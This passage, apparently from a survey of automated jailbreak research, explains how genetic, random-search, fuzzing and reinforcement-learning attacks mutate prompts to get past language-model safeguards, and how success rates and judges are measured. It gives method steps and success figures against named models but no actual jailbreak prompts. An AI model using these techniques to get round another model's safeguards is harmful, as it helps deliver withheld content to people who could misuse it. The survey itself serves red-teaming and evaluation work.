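A genetic algorithm also mutates a pool, called a population, but works in generations. It scores each member with a fitness function, selects some of the fitter ones as parents, and produces children by mutation and crossover. It then selects which children enter the next generation. Because fitness is usually a graded score, a prompt that has not yet succeeded can still become a parent.

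The best-known example is AutoDAN (Liu et al., 2023), a hierarchical genetic algorithm that recombines prompts at two levels, whole paragraphs and single sentences. A language model performs the mutations to keep the text fluent. This helps the prompts pass filters that detect improbable text, which easily catch GCG's garbled suffixes.

AutoDAN calculates each prompt's fitness from the target's loss, which is based on the probabilities that the model assigns to a desired reply. In *LASH*, Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026) therefore class it as a white-box method and test it only on open-weight models. They measured success rates of 70% on Vicuna-7B, 11% on Llama-2-7B and 8% on Llama-3-8B, counting only answers that met the request. AutoDAN-Turbo, despite its name, is a different method that builds a library of attack strategies.

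A genetic search can work without probabilities by scoring the target's reply. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell) uses a moderation service to rate each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1. Its first population is a set of questions from a dataset, with no jailbreak templates. In each generation, a language model applies ten mutation operators and two crossover operators to two or three parents.

Early versions of ToxSearch had the same problem as UCB. With a fixed population size, the prompts quickly converged on a single topic and elicited no toxic replies. Shelar and Desell now let the population grow and set the threshold for the top group as a fraction of the best score so far, 70% by default. Several topics can then survive even if one scores slightly higher. The program also picks more of the weaker prompts as parents when the best score hasn't improved for several generations, and more of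 the strongest when the average score is falling.

In ToxSearch, small changes of wording gave the best balance between finding toxic replies and producing consistent results, while rewriting the whole prompt led to more refusals. These results don't carry over directly to jailbreaking, because a reply's toxicity doesn't reliably indicate whether it contains anything the developer trained the model to withhold. ToxSearch also mutates the question itself, so a prompt can end up asking for something quite different from its ancestor, whereas GPTFuzzer keeps the requested behaviour fixed.

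### Carrying successes from one behaviour to the next

Random search is simpler than fuzzing or a genetic algorithm because it keeps only one candidate at a time. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) combines it with a long template that was written by hand and refined on GPT-3.5. The prompt consists of this template, the requested behaviour and a 25-token suffix. Each iteration changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and keeps the change only if it makes the target more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. The search may run for 10,000 iterations and restart up to ten times.

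The search needs the probability of that first word, so it isn't strictly black-box, though the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens are enough. On OpenAI's models, these probabilities varied even between identical queries, so noise could look like an improvement. The first word also doesn't reliably predict the rest of the answer. With suffixes of around 60 tokens, the target often began by agreeing and then answered an unrelated request.

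Andriushchenko and colleagues improved the search for harder behaviours by starting it from a suffix that had worked for an easier one, which they call self-transfer. The table shows the share of 50 AdvBench behaviours for which GPT-4, as judge, gave the top score.

| Target | Template alone | With random search | With random search and a reused suffix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
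| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text gives 48% instead of 50% for Llama-2-7B without reuse, a difference of one behaviour. On Llama-3-8B, reuse couldn't raise the final rate, but it made the search much faster, and most behaviours then needed fewer than 200 iterations.

Reuse did little against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG suffixes. The template alone succeeded on 8% of behaviours, and random search with reuse raised this only to 12%. A different template, built around an example of compliance, reached 90% without any search. The template also mattered for GPT-4o, where the standard one achieved 0% and a customised version achieved 72% before any suffix search. A good suffix therefore helped a great deal only when the template suited the target.

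*TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) later tested the attack on newer models with only 50 queries per behaviour. It succeeded on 86% of behaviours against Qwen3-14B, 35% against Gemma 3-12B, 3% against Llama 3.2-11B and none against GPT-oss-20B. With so few queries, this mainly tests how well the templates still work on newer models.

JCB (formerly JBFuzz), which Gohil (2025) presents in *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks*, reuses whole templates and needs only the target model's text output. It starts from 20 stories that ChatGPT-4o wrote once, each with a gap where the behaviour is inserted. It then searches over all the behaviours together.

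1. The program picks at random a behaviour that it hasn't yet broken.
2. It picks a story, with a probability proportional to the story's weight. All the weights start at 1.
3. It replaces each word of the story with a synonym with probability 0.5, without touching the request.
4. It sends the prompt to the target and has a judge score the response from 1 to 10. A score above 8.5 counts as a success and adds 1 to the story's weight.

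A story that has worked for many behaviours becomes more likely to be selected for the next one. Unlike GPTFuzzer, JCB never adds the altered stories to the pool, which stays at the original 20. Synonym replacement is more than 400 times faster than having a language model generate each mutation.

Gohil allowed at most 4,000 queries for the 400 text behaviours of HarmBench, an average of ten each. JCB succeeded on an average of 61% of behaviours across 21 mostly older models, compared with 54% for the best black-box baseline. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 37%, compared with 9% for both PAIR and TAP. Its success rate on more recent models was 86% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 24.5% for GPT-4.1 and 8.75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

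JCB's reported figure is 3.4 queries per success on five Llama models, compared with 59 for TAP. Like PAIR's original averages, these figures leave out the failures. JCB succeeded on about 27% of behaviours on those models, so a search that spent its full 4,000 queries would have used about 37 per success.

Gohil's tests on GPT-3.5 show how much the reuse contributes. Stories based on a broad range of themes, with no weighting or synonym replacement, succeeded on 59% of behaviours. Using only the two themes that earlier research had found most effective raised this to 66%. Adding weighting by past success raised it to 70.5%, and adding synonym replacement raised it to 76.75%. Most of the successes therefore came from the stories. The stories still depended on human work, because the instructions given to ChatGPT-4o named the two themes and included five existing jailbreaks as examples. When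 GPT-5.1 wrote the stories instead, it declined to create text that would override another model's safeguards, and JCB's success rate fell to 34.5%.

### Building a pool without collected templates

LASH, by Nafi and colleagues, takes its seeds from other attacks. For each behaviour, it runs PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, using at most 20 queries in total, and adds the prompts they produce to its pool. It uses several attacks because none did best on every target. Among four black-box attacks, TAP had the highest success rate on three of six targets, and the other three each had the highest rate on one.

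LASH gives each of these seed prompts a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and asks a language model to write a new prompt that draws on the seeds in those proportions. A genetic algorithm searches for good weights, while the seeds themselves stay unchanged. It starts with eight random sets of weights, tests the resulting prompts, and keeps the best sets. It then makes small random changes to those sets to produce new ones, without crossover. Fitness is zero if the response contains a typical refusal phrase, and otherwise a judge's score from 0 to 10. LASH also tries leaving some seeds out, since some combinations conflict.

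On JailbreakBench, LASH succeeded on an average of 74.5% of behaviours across the six targets, using a mean of 30 queries and a maximum of 160. TAP came next with 40.7%. On the most resistant target, GPT-5.4-nano, LASH reached 31% and TAP 24%. However, Nafi and colleagues' baselines may have been weak. TAP succeeded on only 17% of behaviours on Vicuna-7B, although it had reached 98% on the larger Vicuna-13B in its original tests, which used other behaviours and another judge. As in those tests, the same model (here GPT-4o-mini) guided the search and judged the final results, which may have inflated the success rates.

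A more direct test of the mixing is to compare LASH's success rate with how often at least one of the original seeds works. On Llama-2-7B, at least one seed worked for 49% of behaviours, and LASH succeeded on 80%. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 65% and 83%. LASH can therefore turn failed prompts into a successful one, but it also had up to 140 further queries, so some of the improvement may come from more attempts.

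*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) starts with an empty pool and searches over simulated conversations. An attacker model writes both the user's messages and the assistant's supposed earlier replies, and the target receives the whole conversation in one query. Like GRAF's edited answers, this requires an interface that accepts a conversation history from the user.

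For each new candidate, the program samples up to two earlier conversations and picks one of five operators at random. Three set up a role, a scenario or additional background. The other two present the request as diagnosing a failed process or explaining a mechanism. The attacker model receives the operator's instructions, the target behaviour, and the sampled conversations with their scores and the judge's reasons. A small model filters out plain refusals, and a larger judge scores the remaining responses from 0 to 5. The program also saves failed conversations, so later candidates can build on near misses that GPTFuzzer would discard.

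To choose which conversations to sample, the program groups them by score and selects group $i$ with probability

$$p_i = 0.9\,\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} + \frac{0.1}{K}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the group's normalised score, $K$ is the number of groups, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the program favours high scores. The last term guarantees each group a small chance of selection, so even conversations with poor scores can still be chosen.

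ContextualJailbreak was allowed up to 100 attempts per behaviour. Against three of four open-weight targets, it scored at least 4, meaning a nearly complete harmful answer, on all 50 HarmBench behaviours tested. Against the fourth, gpt-oss-120B, it reached that score on 40% of behaviours after 10 attempts, 74% after 50 and 90% after 100. It was compared with direct requests, encoded requests, human-written jailbreaks and Crescendo. None of these mutates a pool of prompts, so we can't tell from these results whether searching over conversations is better than searching over templates.

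Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also sent the same content as a single message. Averaged over the four targets, conversations received the maximum score of 5 on 90% of behaviours, and single messages on 29%. This comparison put single messages at a disadvantage, because the search had selected the content for working as a conversation.

They then sent commercial models 40 unchanged conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B. On GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 70% still scored at least 4, compared with 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

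Even when the pool starts empty, the search depends on human-written instructions for its five operators. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues chose these operators from nine candidates by testing how well they worked. The exact set may not matter much. On gpt-oss-20B, the search reached the maximum score on 86% of behaviours with three operators, 88% with five and about 86% with all nine, a difference of about one behaviour.

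### Learning which mutation to use

GPTFuzzer learns which templates are worth mutating, but not which operator to apply. RLbreaker (2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose the operator. A small neural network receives a numerical representation of the current prompt and picks one of the same five operators, which a language model then applies. The reward is the similarity between the target's response and an answer to the same question from a model without safety training, so computing it requires only text from the target.

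RLbreaker's network receives only the current prompt, so it can repeat an operator that has just failed. TrailBlazer, by Yoon and colleagues, also gives its network a record of the last four or five attempts, including each attempt's prompt, operator and reward, and whether the target refused. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the past attempts most relevant to the current prompt.

Yoon and colleagues trained both methods on 364 AdvBench behaviours and tested them on the other 156, with up to 50 queries each.

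| Target | RLbreaker | TrailBlazer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 37.2% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 98.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7% | 96.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 4.5% | 85.3% |

The memory helped most on the two targets where RLbreaker had performed poorly. On GPT-oss-20B, adding the history without the attention mechanism raised success from 4.5% to 74.8%. On Llama 3.2-11B, the same change raised it only from 37.2% to 60.3%, and attention accounted for most of the improvement.

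The 50-query limit doesn't include the queries used in training. The trained network also doesn't always work on a different target. After training on Llama 3.2-11B, TrailBlazer succeeded on 94.9% of behaviours on Qwen3-14B but only 1.3% on GPT-oss-20B. After training on GPT-oss-20B, it succeeded on 93.6% on Llama 3.2-11B and 94.9% on Qwen3-14B. An evaluator who wants to reuse a trained network would therefore do well to train it on a resistant model.

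## How is success measured, and when can two success rates be compared?

The success rates in the previous sections come from experiments with different behaviours, judges and budgets, so a reader can't simply rank them. The scoring alone can change a result by tens of percentage points. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR against Vicuna-7B and got a success rate of 96%, 44% or 34%, depending on which of three scoring procedures they used.

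### What goes into one figure

For $n$ behaviours and at most $K$ attempts at each, Nguyen and colleagues write the usual ASR as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\big].$$

Here $q_i$ is a behaviour, $y_{it}$ is the target's response on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

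The formula includes the judge and the number of attempts but omits several other choices. The responses depend on the target's decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks words and the maximum length of its responses. They also depend on the attacker model and its instructions, so *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes reporting variant sensitivity and union coverage across several versions of an attack.

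Benchmarks can also include requests that don't clearly break the rules they are listed as breaking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked ten requests that an earlier benchmark had listed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A high ASR on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

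Allowing more attempts can greatly raise the measured success rate without making the attack any better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$, that is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison on Llama-2-13B, which reported success rates of 89% for an attack that varies the decoding settings and 31% for GCG. The first attack could succeed with any of 392 responses per request, while GCG had only one.

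Changing the number of responses each attack may draw can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request with DeepInception, a fixed template that wraps it in layers of fiction. On Vicuna, the rephrasing attack led by 32 points when it could draw up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one, but trailed by 50 points when each could draw up to five. The second comparison also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

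### How judges err

Chao and colleagues tested six possible judges for PAIR on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. They took the majority vote of three expert annotators as the correct answer. A false positive is a response that the judge classified as a jailbreak and the annotators did not; a false negative is the reverse.

| Judge | Agreement with annotators | False positive rate | False negative rate |
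|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Refusal-phrase rules from GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

They chose Llama Guard, which agreed with the annotators less often than GPT-4 did but produced fewer false positives and was openly available. Only BERT produced fewer false positives, but it missed three quarters of the jailbreaks.

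Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a success rate. If a share $\alpha$ of the responses are real successes, a test with one response per behaviour will on average report

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is its false positive rate. Take the rates in the table and suppose that half the responses are real successes. GPT-4 would report 54.5% and Llama Guard 30%. If only 5% are real, GPT-4 would report about 20% and Llama Guard about 9%, and roughly three quarters of the successes reported by either judge would be false. The exact figures depend on the mix of responses, since a plain refusal is easier to reject than a vague answer. But the arithmetic explains why judge error matters most for robust targets.

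Judges also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight evaluators to the same GCG responses from two Llama models. The reported ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while one researcher's labels gave 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

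Which model had the higher ASR depended on the evaluator. HarmBench's classifier gave Llama-2 the higher ASR, partly because it missed Llama-3's answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation service gave Llama-3 the higher ASR, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The cutoff also affected the ASR. On one five-point scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score counted.

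The crudest method counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate this way for attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, but the rate was 2.7% with a judge that followed a stricter scoring guide. They read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

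A language model used as a judge can make a similar mistake. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that the judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark accepted 98.63% of the real successes in a test set, but only 29.09% of the responses it accepted were real successes. On those figures, its ASR would be about 75%, compared with 22% from the human labels.

### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

A judge's errors distort the measured success rate more in a search than in a single test. If the judge wrongly rejects a successful response, the search continues and may succeed again, but when the judge wrongly accepts a failure, the search stops and the evaluator records a success.

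Even a small error rate in the judge can make a false success likely when a search uses many queries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of Best-of-N sampling, audits the 20 prompts that were hardest to jailbreak. Almost all the successes the first judge reported on these prompts were false, and the false successes made up about 1.4% of the responses. If such errors were independent, a search with 90 queries would have a 72% chance of recording at least one false success.

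In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and other institutions call this implicit judge hacking. Every extra sample is another chance for the judge to make an error, even though nobody is trying to fool it. Explicit judge hacking can happen when an attack uses the judge's score to decide what to change, because the search keeps any change that raises the score, even if the response is no more harmful. The researchers class PAIR as free of both problems, but the original PAIR stops as soon as its judge reports a success, so it can also end on a false positive.

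One study collected human labels for 6,642 responses to five attacks. An automatic judge had already accepted every response as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other automatic judges did little better than chance.

The sample left out everything the first judge had rejected, including the easy refusals, so "coin flip" is too harsh a description of these judges in general. But an ASR counts only the responses a judge accepts. When the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision (the share of accepted responses that people also rated harmful), Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem because they often made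 the same mistakes. The researchers recommend collecting several accepted responses per behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

### Graded scores

A yes-or-no verdict gives a vague answer the same credit as a complete one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a judge that scores how useful a response would be to the attacker:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

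The judge, a language model, sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. It also rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. Suppose the target answers the request for tomorrow's forecast in Lisbon with "mild, with some cloud". The judge might rate this 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. These become 0.25 and 0.75, and their average gives a score of 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both.

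Souly and colleagues compared nine evaluators with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human score by 0.48 on average, and a grading prompt from PAIR overestimated it by 0.15. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both within about 0.02 of the human score on average. An average StrongREJECT score is not an ASR, because 0.5 could mean perfect answers to half the requests or mediocre answers to all of them.

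A 2024 study argues that older judges differ from human ratings partly because jailbreaks make models less capable. It applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for a model without safety training, and to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers in both tests. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured losses in usefulness of up to 91%. It found no clear link between these losses and an attack's success rate, and more capable models did not have smaller losses. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) argues the opposite for frontier models, so the 2024 finding may not apply to current ones.

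Later comparisons support StrongREJECT but don't agree on the best judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 400 human-labelled responses. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT 89.5%. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used 262 responses from the same collection, leaving out partial successes, and ran the judges on a different language model. StrongREJECT scored 92.0% and JADES 81.3%.

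### Is the answer valid as well as compliant?

A convincing answer can still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues built SEAV, a four-stage judge that checks whether someone could actually follow the answer.

1. A language model splits the response into steps.
2. It searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant to the request.
3. If the response is a procedure, the model works out which steps depend on others and checks that they come in a possible order.
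4. It combines the evidence into a score from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.25 counts as a success.

They tested the third stage on harmless how-to instructions from the website wikiHow. When they put the steps in an impossible order, SEAV withdrew 61.0% of its earlier approvals and StrongREJECT withdrew only 1.5%. SEAV also withdrew 9.6% when the new order still worked, so some of its sensitivity to order doesn't reflect an understanding of the procedure.

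They then re-examined multi-step responses that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Labelled successes examined | Still successes under SEAV | Reclassified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0.0% |

These are disagreements with the earlier labels, and no independent expert has confirmed them as errors. They also come from small samples of one kind of response, so they don't justify scaling down a published ASR.

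SEAV still misses many false answers. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 responses in which models deliberately gave false information in answer to harmful requests. It accepted 42.2% of them, compared with 57.1% for a judge with web search, 79.2% for JADES and 95.5% for StrongREJECT. With another language model and search service, SEAV accepted 18.2%. It also costs about $200 per thousand responses, which makes it hard to use in a long search.

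How strict the test for success should be depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a model refuses should count a wrong but willing answer as a failure of the safeguards, and Wu and colleagues accept this for subjects such as weapons of mass destruction. Someone estimating how much help an attacker would get needs to know whether the answer works. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes, so a reader can calculate the success rate for either purpose.

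### What a success costs

Queries per success often leaves out the failed attacks, as it did for PAIR and JCB. With a 48% success rate and a budget of 90 queries, counting the failures raises PAIR's cost on GPT-4 from 23.7 queries per success to

$$\frac{0.48 \times 23.7 + 0.52 \times 90}{0.48} \approx 121.$$

Queries also differ in how much computation they need. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) add up the arithmetic operations of the target, the attacker model and the judge in *Risk Under Pressure*. On one version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, PAIR succeeded on 75% of HarmBench behaviours within ten steps, while an attack that picks from eight fixed templates succeeded on 67%. But the templates needed 41 trillion operations per behaviour to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 80 trillion for PAIR and 521 trillion for GCG.

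Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target instead, because each call gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. Their step-discounted ASR is the average over all behaviours of

$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\; S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}.$$

$S_i$ is 1 if the attack on behaviour $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. $K_i$ is the number of queries after the first, $N$ is the maximum allowed, and $c$, fixed at 0.2, sets the penalty for using them. If an attack with $N = 20$ succeeds after ten extra queries, it scores $1 - 0.2 \times (10/20)^2 = 0.95$. A success on the last allowed query scores 0.8.

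Because the formula divides by $N$, the same ten queries lower the score very little when the limit is 250, as it was for GCG in those tests. The discounted scores of attacks with different limits are therefore not on the same scale.

The PAIR scores may also have been discounted incorrectly. On three models, the discount lowered PAIR's ASR from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8% and from 60% to 48%. Each discounted score is exactly 80% of the original, the largest reduction the formula allows, which would mean that every success came at the last permitted step. Menon and Cheng write that PAIR used its full 20 iterations, but by their definition an attack ends when it succeeds, and most successes in PAIR's original experiments came in the first two rounds. The calculation may have used the number of iterations run instead of the round in which PAIR succeeded. If so, the discounted scores don't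 measure how quickly PAIR worked.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, like a survival rate in a medical trial. Two ASRs can be soundly compared if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that both ASRs estimate quantities worth comparing. The chance of success in one attempt and the chance of any success in 392 attempts don't meet this condition, just as it is of little use to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The second is measurement validity, which means that the behaviours and the judge actually measure those quantities.

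Two success rates may not be comparable even when the same judge produced both. In their example, two targets each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's responses correctly. It misses more harmful answers from the first target and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. They therefore ask researchers to publish a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack. This problem doesn't affect a team that only wants examples of a weakness to fix, since one real jailbreak is enough for that.

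Published success rates for the same method can differ widely. For PAIR, Chao and colleagues reported 88% on Vicuna-13B, while Menon and Cheng reported 17% on Vicuna-7B.

| | Chao and colleagues | Menon and Cheng |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B |
| Behaviours | 100 from JailbreakBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Attacker model | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 4 12B |
| Judge | Llama Guard | Gemma 4 26B |
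| Budget | 30 streams of 3 rounds | 20 iterations |
| Longest response | 150 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Target's decoding | Temperature 0 (least random) | Default settings |
| ASR | 88% | 17% |

The two success rates share only the behaviours tested, so the drop doesn't show that the smaller Vicuna is safer or that PAIR has stopped working. Response length might explain some of the drop, since Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates fall as the target's responses get longer. The judge might also contribute, because its instructions define separate labels for a harmless request with a safe answer and a harmful request with an unsafe answer, but none for a harmful request that the target refuses.

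The smaller target and budget are less likely to be the main causes. Nguyen and colleagues also ran PAIR against Vicuna-7B, with at most nine responses per behaviour, and it still reached a 34% success rate under the least favourable of their three scoring procedures. This is only weak evidence, because they used a different attacker model, a different judge and 50 AdvBench behaviours. Finding the cause would require repeating the experiment and changing one row of the table at a time.

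## How much do results depend on the seed?

The seed matters most before a search has had any successes. In the clearest test of this, Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer from four pools of seed templates and changed nothing else. When the program attacked each behaviour separately, the best pool succeeded on more than twice as many behaviours as the worst. When it attacked 100 behaviours together and could reuse whatever had worked, the four pools produced similar results.

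### One search, four starting pools

Yu and colleagues first tried all 77 human-written templates on 100 behaviours without mutating them. For 54 behaviours, at least one template worked against Llama-2-7B-Chat, but 47 templates worked on none. GPTFuzzer then attacked the 46 remaining behaviours one at a time, with at most 500 queries each. In a second test, it attacked all 100 behaviours together with 50,000 queries.

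| Starting pool | Resistant behaviours broken | Mean queries | Best new template, all 100 behaviours | Best five combined, all 100 behaviours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The five most successful templates | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

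None of the 77 templates had worked on any of the 46 resistant behaviours, so every search in the first test started from templates that had failed. The five best templates had succeeded only on other behaviours, but a few mutations made them work on these too. A template's success on easy behaviours is evidently a good guide to how close it is to working on hard ones.

The templates that had never worked were slower but still produced 21 successes. Each success came from a single mutation of the original templates, because the pool can't grow during a search for one behaviour. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates still contain basic jailbreaking techniques. Some may have been too weak for Llama-2, and others may have failed because its developers had trained it to refuse them.

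In the second test this pool nearly caught up. Yu and colleagues credit the ample budget, but 50,000 queries for 100 behaviours is 500 per behaviour, the same as in the first test. A better explanation is that the search could now build on its successes, because a mutated template that worked on one easy behaviour joined the pool and became a starting point for later mutations. The five best templates broke 93 behaviours, which must include at least 39 of the 46 resistant ones. Separate searches for each of those 46 had broken only 21.

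So the seed had a large effect on the search's speed and a much smaller one on the share of behaviours it could eventually break. A success rate at a fixed budget reflects both, because a slow search that runs out of queries counts as a failure. The remaining differences in the second test may be mostly due to chance. The best template found was weaker when the search started from the 30 templates that had worked than from the 47 that hadn't, which is hard to explain by template quality, and the paper gives only one result for each pool.

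The saving in queries also disappears once the screening is counted. To find the five best templates, Yu and colleagues had sent Llama-2 all 77 templates with each of the 100 behaviours, which took 7,700 queries. The search from those five then took about 1,030 queries on the 46 behaviours, for a total of about 8,730. The search from the unsorted pool took about 8,170. Screening would save queries only if the evaluator then used the selected templates for more behaviours.

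#### When few templates are left

A pool can also be too small. Yu and colleagues repeated the second test on two other models, using only templates that had failed on all 100 behaviours. Three templates qualified for ChatGPT, and the search turned them into one that worked on every behaviour. Only one qualified for Vicuna-7B. The best new template worked on about 40% of behaviours and the best five on just over 65%, although Vicuna was the easiest of the three targets and an unaltered human template had worked on 99%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of templates to choose from. Crossover, the most effective single operator in their Llama-2 tests, also has nothing to combine at the start if the pool contains only one template.

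This complicates a later test by Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025) of VERA, their method for training an attacker model to write jailbreaks. They reran GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN on 50 HarmBench behaviours with Vicuna-7B as the target, generating 100 prompts per behaviour. Both methods did slightly better than VERA with their usual templates, but worse when limited to templates that couldn't jailbreak Vicuna unaided.

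Lochab and colleagues conclude that the older methods led because they started with templates that already worked. That's probably right, but removing those templates may also have left very few to mutate. If GPTFuzzer used its original collection, only one template would have remained by Yu and colleagues' count, although the two teams used different behaviours and judges. A fairer test would replace each working template with one that failed, keeping the pool the same size.

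### PAIR's instructions

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested each of PAIR's three sets of attacker instructions at depths of one, two and three rounds. They used 100 HarmBench behaviours, sampled to match the benchmark's mix of subjects, with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Each run used a single stream.

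| Instructions | Mistral-7B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 28% | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| Mean of the three | 20% | 40% | 59% | 31.3% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Broken by at least one | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

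PAIR's success rate on Mistral is 69% if only the best result is reported. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two measures to show what this figure leaves out.

#### Variant sensitivity

Their variant sensitivity measure compares the best version of an attack with the average version:

$$\text{variant sensitivity} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all versions do equally well and approaches 1 if a single version does well and the rest almost always fail. On Mistral, the nine combinations of instructions and depth have a mean ASR of 39.7%, so the measure is

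$$\frac{69 - 39.7}{69} = 0.425.$$

In other words, the average version achieves 42.5% less than the best one. The figure for Qwen is 0.312.

Most of this comes from depth, not from the seed. Six of the nine versions stopped after one or two rounds, which lowers the mean. With three rounds for every version, the mean on Mistral is 59% and the sensitivity is only

$$\frac{69 - 59}{69} = 0.145.$$

The same calculation for Qwen gives 0.11. The choice among PAIR's three sets of instructions therefore matters, but much less than one would infer from the headline figure of 0.425. The measure also depends on which versions the researchers include, since adding a few that almost never succeed lowers the mean and raises the sensitivity without changing the attack.

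#### Union coverage

Union coverage is the share of behaviours broken by at least one version:

$$\text{union coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\right|}{|P|}.$$

Here $S(v)$ is the set of behaviours that version $v$ broke, and $P$ is the full set tested. Suppose that, out of five behaviours, one version breaks the first three and another breaks the third and fourth. Union coverage is then four out of five, or 80%, although the better version alone breaks only 60%.

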